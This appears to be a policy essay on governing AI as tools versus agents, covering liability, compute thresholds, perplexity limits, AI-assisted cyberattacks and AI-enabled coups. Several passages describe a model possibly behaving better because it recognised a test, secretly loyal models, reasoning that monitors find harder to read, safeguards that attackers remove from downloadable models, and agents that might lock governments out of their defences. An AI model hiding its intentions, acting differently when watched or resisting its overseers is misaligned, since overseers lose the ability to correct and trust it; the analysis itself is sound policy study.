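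The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, though only one Republican. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford call its liability rules ambitious but point out that most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. Companies that broke the rules would also face civil penalties, and states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Penalties normally go to the government, so a victim would still need the liability rules to recover her losses.

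That rule suits an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim had no contract with the developer and no chance to refuse the risk. More people may soon be in that position. Another bill, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, would require certain online platforms to admit agents that consumers have authorised to shop for them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

The SAFE AI Act's rule would help a patient much less if her doctor followed a model's bad advice. A court might decide that the model took no action against her, because the doctor wrote the prescription. The AI LEAD Act avoids this problem by covering software that makes decisions or helps people make them. Congress could fix the SAFE AI Act with similar wording, so that a developer's liability didn't depend on who took the final step.

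### Which liability rules survive the change

| Rule | If systems are tools | If systems are agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Shows who gave and who followed bad advice | Shows what the agent did and who allowed it | Robust |
| Compulsory insurance | Useful where existing policies leave gaps | Important, especially for harm to third parties | Robust, worth more for agents |
| User liability | Encourages careful decisions | Fair only for choices the user controlled | Changes in value |
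| Developer liability for autonomous acts | Little or no use | Fills a large gap | Reverses |
| Developer liability for foreseeable misuse | Useful | Useful | Robust |

Keeping records is cheap compared with holding a trial without evidence. Companies have to keep them for as long as victims can sue. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would let victims sue for up to six years after discovering an injury. The EU directive generally allows claims until ten years after a product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

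Compulsory insurance is more useful for agents than for tools, partly because many professionals who use tools are already insured. A doctor's malpractice policy may pay for an overdose even if an AI system suggested it. Nobody carries similar insurance for a stranger whose server an agent damages unless the law requires it. An insurer would also need to know when a customer gives an agent new permissions, since the premium for a system that suggests orders could be far too low for one that places them.

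Whether a user should be liable depends most on how much she decided. If a doctor uses an AI tool, liability gives her a reason to check the dose. If she uses an agent, the same rule could make her pay for an order she never saw, while the developer that could have prevented it paid nothing. A user should still answer for the goal she set and the access she gave. Reed and colleagues mention a United Nations model law under which the user of an automated contracting system is responsible for its transactions, unless the other side knew or should have realised that it was behaving in an unintended way. If a hospital's agent ordered 1,100 vials instead of 1,000, the hospital would probably have to pay for them. If it ordered ten million, the hospital probably would not, because the supplier should have realised that something was wrong and checked.

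Developer liability for autonomous acts is the only rule in the table that clearly reverses. It is useless for tools because they don't act. It could even do some harm if companies responded by having a person approve everything, because every mistake would then count as a human decision and the developer would escape liability. A legislature can avoid this by making the developer liable for harm from a system's outputs as well as its actions, and reducing that liability when a person had a real chance to prevent the harm and carelessly failed to.

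Holding developers liable for foreseeable misuse works for both tools and agents because the developer contributes to the harm in a similar way. A fraudster might ask a tool to write convincing letters from a bank or tell an agent to send them, and he is unlikely to have enough money to repay his victims. Courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime, so a legislature would probably have to state when a developer is liable. It should limit the rule to misuse that the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Without that limit, the maker of a chemistry tutor would have to insure against poisonings by anyone who had ever used it.

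The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would impose the broadest liability for models that anyone can download. A developer that released one would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. The developer would therefore be liable if someone added a scaffold that turned a downloaded tool into an agent, and the agent caused such harm. The bill would also discourage open releases, including those that help defenders find security flaws, because a developer can't withdraw a model once other people have copies.

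## What can limits on computing power achieve in each case?

A court can act only after an AI system has harmed somebody. A government that wants to act earlier can regulate computing power, since the most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips, and chips are much easier to count than a model's goals. It can do this in three ways:

- Training rules apply once a developer has used more than a set amount of computation to build a model.
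- Inference rules would limit the computation that companies use to run finished models, or make them report it.
- Chip controls restrict who can buy the hardware that both activities need.

Training compute affects how capable a model is, while inference compute affects how much work it does. A tool's output is useful only if somebody reads it, so inference compute matters much more for agents.

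### The thresholds now in law

Regulators measure training in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26 operations. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York amended its law in March to follow California's closely (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026), and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). Illinois followed in July with a law that also requires an annual independent audit (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

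None of these laws caps the computation a developer may use. Developers that cross the threshold must, for example, publish safety information and report incidents. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The computation total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work to the later stages of training.

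The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, based on criteria that include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users.

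A training compute threshold applies equally to tools and agents. This helps early on, when nobody knows how customers will use a model. But adding a scaffold takes no training compute, so a customer can turn an advisory tool into an agent without moving the model closer to the threshold. Regulators can use the threshold to decide which developers must test their models and report on them, but they need another criterion to decide which uses need supervision.

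### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes *C* operations to train today, then after *t* years it takes

*C* / 6^*t*

A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. It would fall below the European threshold in about 15 months. If a legislature spent two years negotiating a law to regulate that capability, new models with it could already be exempt by the time the law passed.

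Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article. The developer would still need a great deal of computing power for experiments, but those don't count towards the threshold for any one model.

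In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the disclosure as bad news for any agreement that depends on monitoring compute. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, might still have used more than 10^26, and the word "most" does leave room for exceptions.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wants legislators to lower the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs, as the company has recommended since June. He says the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on 10^26 alone (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower figure could burden small developers and help well-funded ones (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Keeping the $500 million revenue test for the heaviest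 duties would answer much of that objection.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, though, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above the old threshold of 10^26 will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. By then a fixed threshold may cover many models that are no longer remarkable while missing remarkable models that were trained more efficiently. Legislators would do better to treat the threshold as a first filter, let a regulator revise it every year, and add a test of what the model can do.

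### 100,000 agents or two million readers

A data centre that produces 10 million tokens a second can run 100,000 agents at once if each agent uses 100 tokens a second. A second data centre of the same size adds another 100,000.

If the same data centre produced only advice, people would have to read it. People read at about five tokens a second, so reading everything would take 2 million people at any moment, or 6 million employees working eight-hour shifts. An organisation with 2,000 analysts could read 0.1% of the output. Human attention is therefore the limit in the tool case, and buying more chips doesn't raise it.

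A tool can use the spare computation to reason before it answers. If it generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning for every token it displays, 2,000 readers are enough to keep the whole data centre busy. So inference compute still matters for tools, but it goes into better answers, with diminishing gains from extra reasoning. When Toby Ord plotted the results of a reasoning model in 2025, its scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each further gain of the same size took several times as much computation as the last.

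Suppose a tenfold increase in thinking raises a tool's score on some test from 70 to 80. If a government cut the data centre's computing power by 90%, the analysts' tool would score 70 again, a real but perhaps tolerable loss. An operator of agents would have to shrink its workforce from 100,000 to 10,000, or keep all of them and let each think a tenth as much. Much of agents' power comes from their number, which falls in proportion to the cut.

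The limit would therefore be most useful against dangers that need many agents working at once, such as a government watching every citizen. It would do almost nothing to stop somebody from getting one piece of dangerous advice. This data centre could produce a 2,000-token answer in a five-thousandth of a second, or in a fifth of a second if each token of the answer took 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

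### Ord's argument about inference

Early in 2025, Ord argued that governance would have to change if developers improved AI mainly by using more computation each time they ran it. If the first agents able to do most human work needed 10,000 tokens a second instead of 100, a data centre that could have run 100,000 of them could run only 1,000, so society would have more time to adapt. A thief who copied the model would gain little without a data centre to run it on. But training thresholds would not count the computation that made the system so capable.

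*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) similarly criticized the laws that governments were then drafting for assuming that capability came from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo pointed to growing evidence that this approach was reaching its limits and that companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. OpenAI's GPT-5 soon seemed to support this view, since it took less training compute than GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*).

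Cotra and Denain measured a faster fall in prediction error, which suggests that pretraining has since recovered. Pretraining matters as much as ever, but Caputo's doubts about training thresholds still look right, now because developers get more from each operation.

The breathing space that Ord described may also be short. He distinguished between computation spent on serving customers and computation spent inside training. A developer can let a model think for a long time about hard problems, then train the next model to give the same answers quickly, so that every copy benefits with little computation. If an agent needs half as many tokens for the same job, the data centre can run twice as many agents, so a fixed limit on inference becomes less effective in much the same way as a fixed training threshold.

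Inference inside AI companies therefore deserves at least as much attention from regulators as inference for customers. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 was one it used internally and had not released. A rule that counted only public services would have excluded the agents most able to speed up AI research.

Companies could start reporting before anyone agrees on a limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, how much of its AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee its agents. These figures are much more informative together, because the same chips could answer doctors' questions in the morning and run research agents at night, and total computing power would look the same. But the reports are voluntary, so a company could stop publishing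 them just when they became alarming.

### What chip controls still hold back

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. An exporter needs a licence to sell chips that exceed certain performance limits. Like the old controls on "high-performance computers", these limits need frequent revision. They also can't recover chips that a country has already bought or smuggled in.

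Controls on chips delay a rival's training more than they prevent it. Suppose a country has a tenth of the leader's computing power but learns of every improvement in training at the same time. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the country would match any given model about 15 months later, or about 31 months later with a hundredth of the computing power. The delay would be longer if the leader kept its methods secret, which is why the disclosure about Claude worried backslashN. Plan A, a proposed international plan, would make algorithmic progress public on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit it. That assumption fails if small clusters are large enough.

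Even if chip controls could no longer prevent a country from training a model, they would still limit what it could do with the finished one. It could copy the model in an afternoon, but running 100,000 agents would take a large data centre, which is hard to build secretly. The government restricting chips could therefore keep some control over the number of agents for a while longer.

This second protection is weak if the systems are tools. A head of state who wants advice on winning a war or crushing an opposition party needs good answers for a few dozen officials. Fifty officials reading constantly, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning behind each token they read, would use 2.5% of the example data centre's computing power. To prevent that, chip controls would have to stop almost all serious computing in the country.

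### OpenAI's proposal to limit prediction

Since the number of operations is a poor guide to capability, Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that companies measure how well their models predict text. Suppose a model reads a passage of *N* tokens and gives the *i*-th token, before seeing it, a probability of *p*ᵢ. Its average loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), where *n* = *N*

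and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would promise not to push their models past common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understood and could monitor what the models were doing. They would also agree on ways to test models and check one another's safety claims. Pachocki didn't name a first limit (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

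Perplexity has several advantages over a count of operations. It reflects gains from more efficient methods, condenses broad ability into one number, and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do. A company can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which could matter a great deal if the dangerous behaviour appears during that stage, because the company could stop beforehand.

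Perplexity is a poor measure for comparing companies, however. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that scores depend on the test data and on how each model divides text into tokens. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. The same post broadly welcomes the proposal but observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released nearly three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed almost everything OpenAI achieved in that time.

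Kaplan objects to perplexity as the basis for a limit on three grounds, and the first is that it ignores reinforcement learning. The Chinese report gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

| Model | Prediction loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

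A rule that barred any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their products. A company might change how it ends pretraining, or train partly on a different objective, and still have an equally good product after reinforcement learning. Customers never see the loss, but they would notice a drop in general capability, so a company has much less to gain from faking one.

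His third objection is that he expects a shift towards reinforcement learning. Companies might start with smaller predictors, and might even slip ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't count it.

### Would the limit favour agents over tools?

Suppose one company builds advisers and relies on better prediction, while another uses as much reinforcement learning as it likes. In Kaplan's figures, loss fell by 0.028 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and the score rose by 10 points. By a rough calculation at that rate, the first company would have to lower its loss by about 0.062, to 0.842, to match o3, which scored 22 points above GPT-4o. The second could match o3 at a loss of 0.902. A limit on computing power that stopped loss from falling below a value between those two figures would stop the first company and let the second continue.

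The calculation fits a line to only two models, both with some later training, so the 0.842 is only illustrative. The direction still seems fairly reliable, because a company can make up for a weaker predictor with reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't restrict.

Reinforcement learning can produce tools as well as agents. Developers use it to train models that solve mathematics problems and print the answer, and such a model is a tool if a person decides what to do with the result. But developers also use it to teach models to carry out long tasks, so the commercial effect would probably be to make agents more capable relative to tools.

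A strict limit on computing power would hurt Bengio's honest predictor most, because the argument for its safety depends on not using reinforcement learning on consequences to make up for weaker prediction. The limit could stop developers from improving the predictor just when more computing power was supposed to make it safer, while they continued to train agents.

OpenAI has a serious reply. 机器之心 reports OpenAI's finding that as models become better predictors and their loss falls, they can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra has become somewhat harder to read. People who monitor agents rely heavily on that reasoning. If it stops being informative, a weaker predictor with a lot of reinforcement learning might be easier to supervise than a stronger one with little. If Barak is right that a strong predictor is most of what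 it takes to build a capable agent, limiting predictors would also limit agents to some extent.

Kaplan concedes the problem with written reasoning but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. He also offers some evidence that stronger predictors are easier to align. Four Claude models went through later training together, and an automated audit then scored each for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. Scores fell steadily as model size increased, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Results from four models at one company can't establish whether stronger predictors are easier to align, and Anthropic would presumably prefer a policy that leaves it free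 to pretrain.

Anthropic has acted against that interest in one respect, though. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on security and alignment instead.

Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for a compromise. Kaplan would keep prediction loss as an early warning and add tests of general capability after reinforcement learning, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and figures on how far AI is speeding up AI research. He also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new internal model for capabilities research. Prediction loss shouldn't be the limit by itself, because any version that covers the finished system would remove most of the bias towards agents.

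### Who would go without

| Lever | If systems are tools | If systems are agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold that triggers tests and reports | Useful if often revised | Useful if often revised | Robust |
| Reporting of inference compute | Of modest use | Shows roughly how many agents a company could run | Changes in value |
| Tight limit on inference compute | Rations useful advice | Limits the number of agents | Reverses |
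| Chip controls | Delay training, but leave enough for a small elite | Delay training and limit the number of agents | Changes in value |
| Limit on prediction alone | Holds back honest predictors | Encourages more reinforcement learning | Reverses |

A tight inference limit could do real harm if the systems were tools, because somebody would have to decide who got the remaining advice. If access were sold, a bank would outbid a rural clinic, and if the government allocated it, ministries might come first. Ord foresaw a milder version of this problem even without a limit, since the best answers become expensive when they take a lot of computation, and rich customers can buy more of it.

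Concentration also increases the danger that Karnofsky worried about most. The example data centre could give 2 million people quick answers, or give 2,000 people answers that each use 1,000 times as much computation. If a limit left a country with one such data centre and its government took all of its capacity, officials would have much better advice than anyone trying to hold them to account, even without any AI agents.

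A cap on each customer would do less harm than a cap on the total. Companies that rent out computing power could check customers' identities and refuse to let any of them run more than, say, 1,000 agents without a licence. In the example, 1,000 agents produce 100,000 tokens a second, far more than one person can read. A hospital with hundreds of doctors might need more, so the law could give it a separate allowance for each doctor.

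Even a per-customer cap wouldn't cleanly separate tools from agents. An allowance of 5,000 tokens a second would let a doctor read a model's output continuously, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning behind about every word, but it could also run 50 agents. To tell which the doctor was doing, a regulator would have to check the permissions and logs. The cap would still stop one customer from quietly running 100,000 agents.

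## Does misuse matter more when AI has no goals of its own?

A system that only gives advice is less likely than an agent to escape human control, but it is just as helpful to a fraudster or a dictator as to a doctor. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) divides the catastrophic risks into destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to AI. Limiting AI to advice mainly reduces the third risk, so people who misuse AI would account for a larger share of the remaining danger. A cap on computing power limits how much customers can do with AI, whether their purpose is harmful or legitimate.

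The same is true of an agent that has no aims of its own and faithfully carries out its operator's orders. It may never act against its operator, but the danger to everyone else still depends on what the operator wants.

### A bigger share of a smaller danger

Misuse can become a larger share of the danger even while the amount of misuse falls. Let *m* be the expected harm from misuse and *l* the expected harm from loss of control. Leaving accidents aside, the share due to misuse is

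*m* / (*m* + *l*)

Suppose that misuse causes 4 units of harm with tools and 8 with agents, while loss of control causes 1 unit with tools and 12 with agents. Misuse then makes up 80% of the harm with tools but only 40% with agents, even though agents double the harm it causes. A ministry that set its budget by these shares would mistakenly cut spending on preventing misuse when agents arrived. If better hospital security prevents a quarter of the harm from misuse, it prevents one unit with tools and two with agents.

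There is good reason to expect agents to increase misuse, because a tool can supply skill that a criminal lacks, while an agent can also supply labour. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a hacker works 40 hours a week and needs 20 hours for each target. If a tool halves that time, he can attack four targets a week instead of two. If an agent does nearly everything and needs only six minutes of his attention per target, he can attack 400. He also has less reason than a hospital to keep a person checking the agent's work, because his victims suffer the consequences of its mistakes.

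*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists customer checks and stronger security among the measures against deliberate harm, and building AI that isn't an agent among the measures against harm that originates with AI itself. A government that chose tools over agents would still need the measures against deliberate harm.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

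Biology is the field where experts have worried most about advice alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with practical work. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks modelled on making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

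Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that AI was no help. Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers expected, which made an effect harder to detect. They calculated that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. When they later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

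AI helped much more with work on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Novices struggled to get accurate answers on one of the core tasks because the models often recommended the wrong materials.

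Models have improved a great deal since then. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks of the trial, and agents can now finish computer tasks that take a person a working week. Hong and colleagues add that newer models built for biology make fewer of the errors that held their participants back, and warn against treating the trial as a worst case. An agent connected to automated laboratory equipment could also replace some of the manual work, a possibility the trial didn't test.

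Safeguards have changed too. The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, which are programs that screen out dangerous requests, but several developers strengthened such protections in 2025. Their customers therefore get more capable models with more safeguards, while people who download a model get the extra capability and can usually remove the safeguards.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

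Hacking needs no laboratory, and agents have already made it easier. In September, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, but there had been no clear surge in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). There was still no clear surge on 3 November (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

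CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes how these attacks work. The attackers take scaffolds that security firms use to test defences and connect them to cheap downloadable models, or to models they reach through illegal resellers. The resulting agent scans all of a target's internet-facing systems for weaknesses and tries to exploit them in quick succession. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of their systems.

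"A marked rise" gives no number, and some victims may have become better at recognising AI. But the NCSC's explanation fits the idea that agents mainly add labour. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC found the attackers used no new kinds of weakness, and that the agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agents worked faster and more thoroughly than people, learned from their failures immediately and cost little to run. They were also noisy, so defenders could detect them, though later versions may be stealthier.

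Agents can replace skill as well. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference about an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target to an AI agent and asked it for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found a flaw and exploited it. A tool could have explained the flaw, but the attacker would have had to search for it and understand the results.

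Ordinary good security is a robust policy, and the NCSC thinks it would have prevented nearly everything it saw. But old flaws may not remain the main problem for long. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC now advises organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours.

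### Thousands of flaws and 217 fixes

An organisation can't install a fix that nobody has written. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security researchers access to its strongest models to find flaws in important software. By 2 November it had produced 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had listed 7,349 in its public ledger (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Removing duplicates and withdrawn reports leaves 5,276 flaws, of which the ledger marked only 217 (about 4%) as fixed.

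The true number of fixes is probably higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it misses flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. In a survey, partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, but fewer than half of the partners disclosed how many they had fixed.

People are the bottleneck at several stages. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000. The company has since sent many unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were confirmed as minor.

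Attackers have made little use of these discoveries so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, only two of which are known to have been exploited. The backlog of unrepaired flaws is still a reason for governments to spend any additional money on repairs rather than more searching. They could pay open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and fund laboratories that test fixes. AI agents can help write the fixes, but someone has to check that a fix to a hospital's software doesn't break it.

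### One model with three sets of refusals

Security researchers often need help with exactly the tasks that a developer would refuse to do for a criminal. Staged access deals with this by giving customers more freedom once the developer has checked who they are. Todd (2026), in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, describes the three tiers that Anthropic introduced in October:

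- Defense Access is for people who protect systems, including regional hospitals, small utilities and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws.
- Red Team Access adds authorised attempts to break into systems. It is open only to organisations, and the software still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or mass disruption.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and covers tests of systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

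Anthropic tested the tiers on simulated multi-stage attacks. The safeguards on the ordinary model blocked every attempt at the first prompt, and those on Defense Access blocked 46 of 50. Those on Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, the same success rate as with no safeguards. For attacks like these, safety at that tier depends on approving the right customers, and a stolen account would be almost as useful to a criminal as an unprotected model. Anthropic therefore requires customers in the programme to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, although it plans to offer an alternative.

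Staged access is useful for both tools and agents. With an agent, the developer can also use software to block a dangerous action after the model has accepted the request.

None of this protects against the misuse of models that people run on their own computers. Loui said many attackers use older downloadable models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because their safeguards are easy to overcome. A government could stop developers from releasing the most dangerous models, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect such restrictions to delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months.

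The value of a delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix during it. Glasswing's ledger shows 217 fixes in about seven months, or 31 a month. At that pace, a six-month delay would let maintainers fix 186 of the 5,059 flaws still outstanding. If they worked ten times faster, they could fix more than a third. Limiting downloads and funding repairs therefore work better in combination.

A regulator that reviews downloadable models should test them as agents even if the developer intends them only to give advice, because anyone can add a scaffold that turns a model into an agent. Most models don't need such a review, and restricting them all would take away cheap software that defenders can inspect and run privately.

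### Why Bengio now worries more about people

The people in charge of an AI system can often switch off safeguards that outsiders would usually have to get past. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a worldwide dictatorship built with AI is probably more likely than loss of control.

He gave two main reasons. He has become more hopeful about preventing loss of control, because he thinks his honest predictor can do it. He also expects AI to make a dictatorship harder to remove than those of the twentieth century, by helping its rulers watch the population, shape public opinion, find opponents and develop new weapons. The first reason only increases dictatorship's share of the total risk. If his design fails or companies don't adopt it, loss of control could still be the greater danger, even though dictatorship would be no less likely. A successful design wouldn't help prevent dictatorship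 either, since his safety guarantee doesn't cover people who use the predictor to do harm.

In a 2025 analysis, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group might use AI to stage a coup. They identify three dangers, which depend on AI autonomy to different degrees.

One misuse risk is that AI systems replace soldiers and officials and are loyal only to the head of the institution. This requires agents, since a tool leaves the soldiers and officials in place. Another is secret loyalty, in which someone trains a model to serve their own interests while it appears to serve everyone. A tool with a secret loyalty could give slightly slanted advice in thousands of offices, while an agent could wait and then act everywhere at once. The third is exclusive access, in which a few people get far better strategic advice than their opponents. A tool would be enough to give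 them this advantage, even if they still had to carry out every step themselves.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that an automated army would be an attractive target for hackers. An ordinary cyberattack can disable an army's equipment, but if an automated army had weak security, a foreign intruder or a single engineer could also take command of it.

### When nobody has to agree

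A ruler whose AI systems are only tools still needs many willing people. For example, a president who loses an election and wants to hold the capital by force might need 5,000 soldiers and police. If only 2% of a force of 20,000 would obey a plainly illegal order, the president has 400 people, and good advice from an AI tool can't replace the rest. If AI agents could operate the drones, cameras and communications with a human staff of 200, those 400 supporters would be enough.

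Refusals like this have mattered. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow the same kind of disobedience.

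Human refusal is not a dependable safeguard, though. Many regimes have found enough soldiers to fire on crowds, and a tool could help them find more. It could search messages for signs of disloyalty, letting a leader dismiss likely objectors beforehand. It could also divide an illegal operation into small jobs that look harmless to the people who do them. Tools therefore weaken this safeguard, while obedient agents can remove it.

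One remedy is to require agents to refuse illegal orders, especially in armies, police forces and government offices. An agent has no family or pension to lose, so it might refuse more reliably than a frightened soldier or official. But it could also mistake a lawful order for part of a coup and lock the government out of its own defences, in which case the remedy would have caused a loss of control.

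A reasonable compromise is for the agent to stop work and report the order to a court or a parliamentary committee, but to do nothing else to resist. People could then correct a mistaken refusal. The rule would also have to cover changes to the agent, because a president who could retrain it without anyone else's approval would remove the refusal. Requiring two independent institutions to approve such changes would help, unless the president controlled both or could change the law that the agent follows.

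A president who tried to seize power with AI agents would also be taking a risk. If the agents replaced the people who might object and then stopped obeying, those people couldn't help, and the attempt could leave nobody in control of the AI.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments had a chance to protect the human check on the use of force in November 2026, when they met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without a person's decision. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

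They didn't get it, because the talks took place under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so all 128 parties had to agree. After a session that ran until almost 5 a.m. on 21 November, they settled for a mandate to develop an agreement that may not be legally binding. Bot Mutiny attributes the failure to Russian objections, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

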